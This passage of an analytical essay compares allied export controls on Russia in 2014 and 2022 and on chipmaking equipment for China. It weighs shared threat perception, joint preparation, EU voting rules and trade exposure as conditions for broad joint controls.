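| Russia, 2014 | Partly | Large | Coordinated sanctions | Narrow controls |
| Russia, 2022 | Yes | Large | Prepared the controls together | Broad, closely matching controls within about a day |
| Chipmaking equipment for China, 2022–23 | No | Larger | US acted first, then negotiated | Dutch and Japanese licensing; no EU control |

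In these cases, the allies adopted broad joint controls only when they agreed that they faced a grave military threat. That agreement, and the common aim that came with it, looks necessary, because in 2014 they coordinated without it and produced little.

Joint preparation was necessary for the EU to act as quickly as it did in 2022, but probably not for it to act at all, since European governments were already considering an export ban that January.

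EU law required all 27 governments to agree to the sanctions, but it did not determine whether they would. Even under majority voting, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands could together have blocked a common chip control. The concentration of the lithography industry and Washington's unilateral rules contributed to the difference by affecting who negotiated and how much resentment followed, but the allies would still have disagreed about China without them.

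Trade is the hardest condition to rank. The 2022 controls on Russia show that a grave threat can outweigh large losses, so low trade exposure was not necessary. But Calcara and Schott point out that the Cold War controls were easier to sustain because the two blocs traded so little. If Europe had sold as little to China as it once sold to the Soviet bloc, its governments might have accepted American aims without feeling directly threatened.
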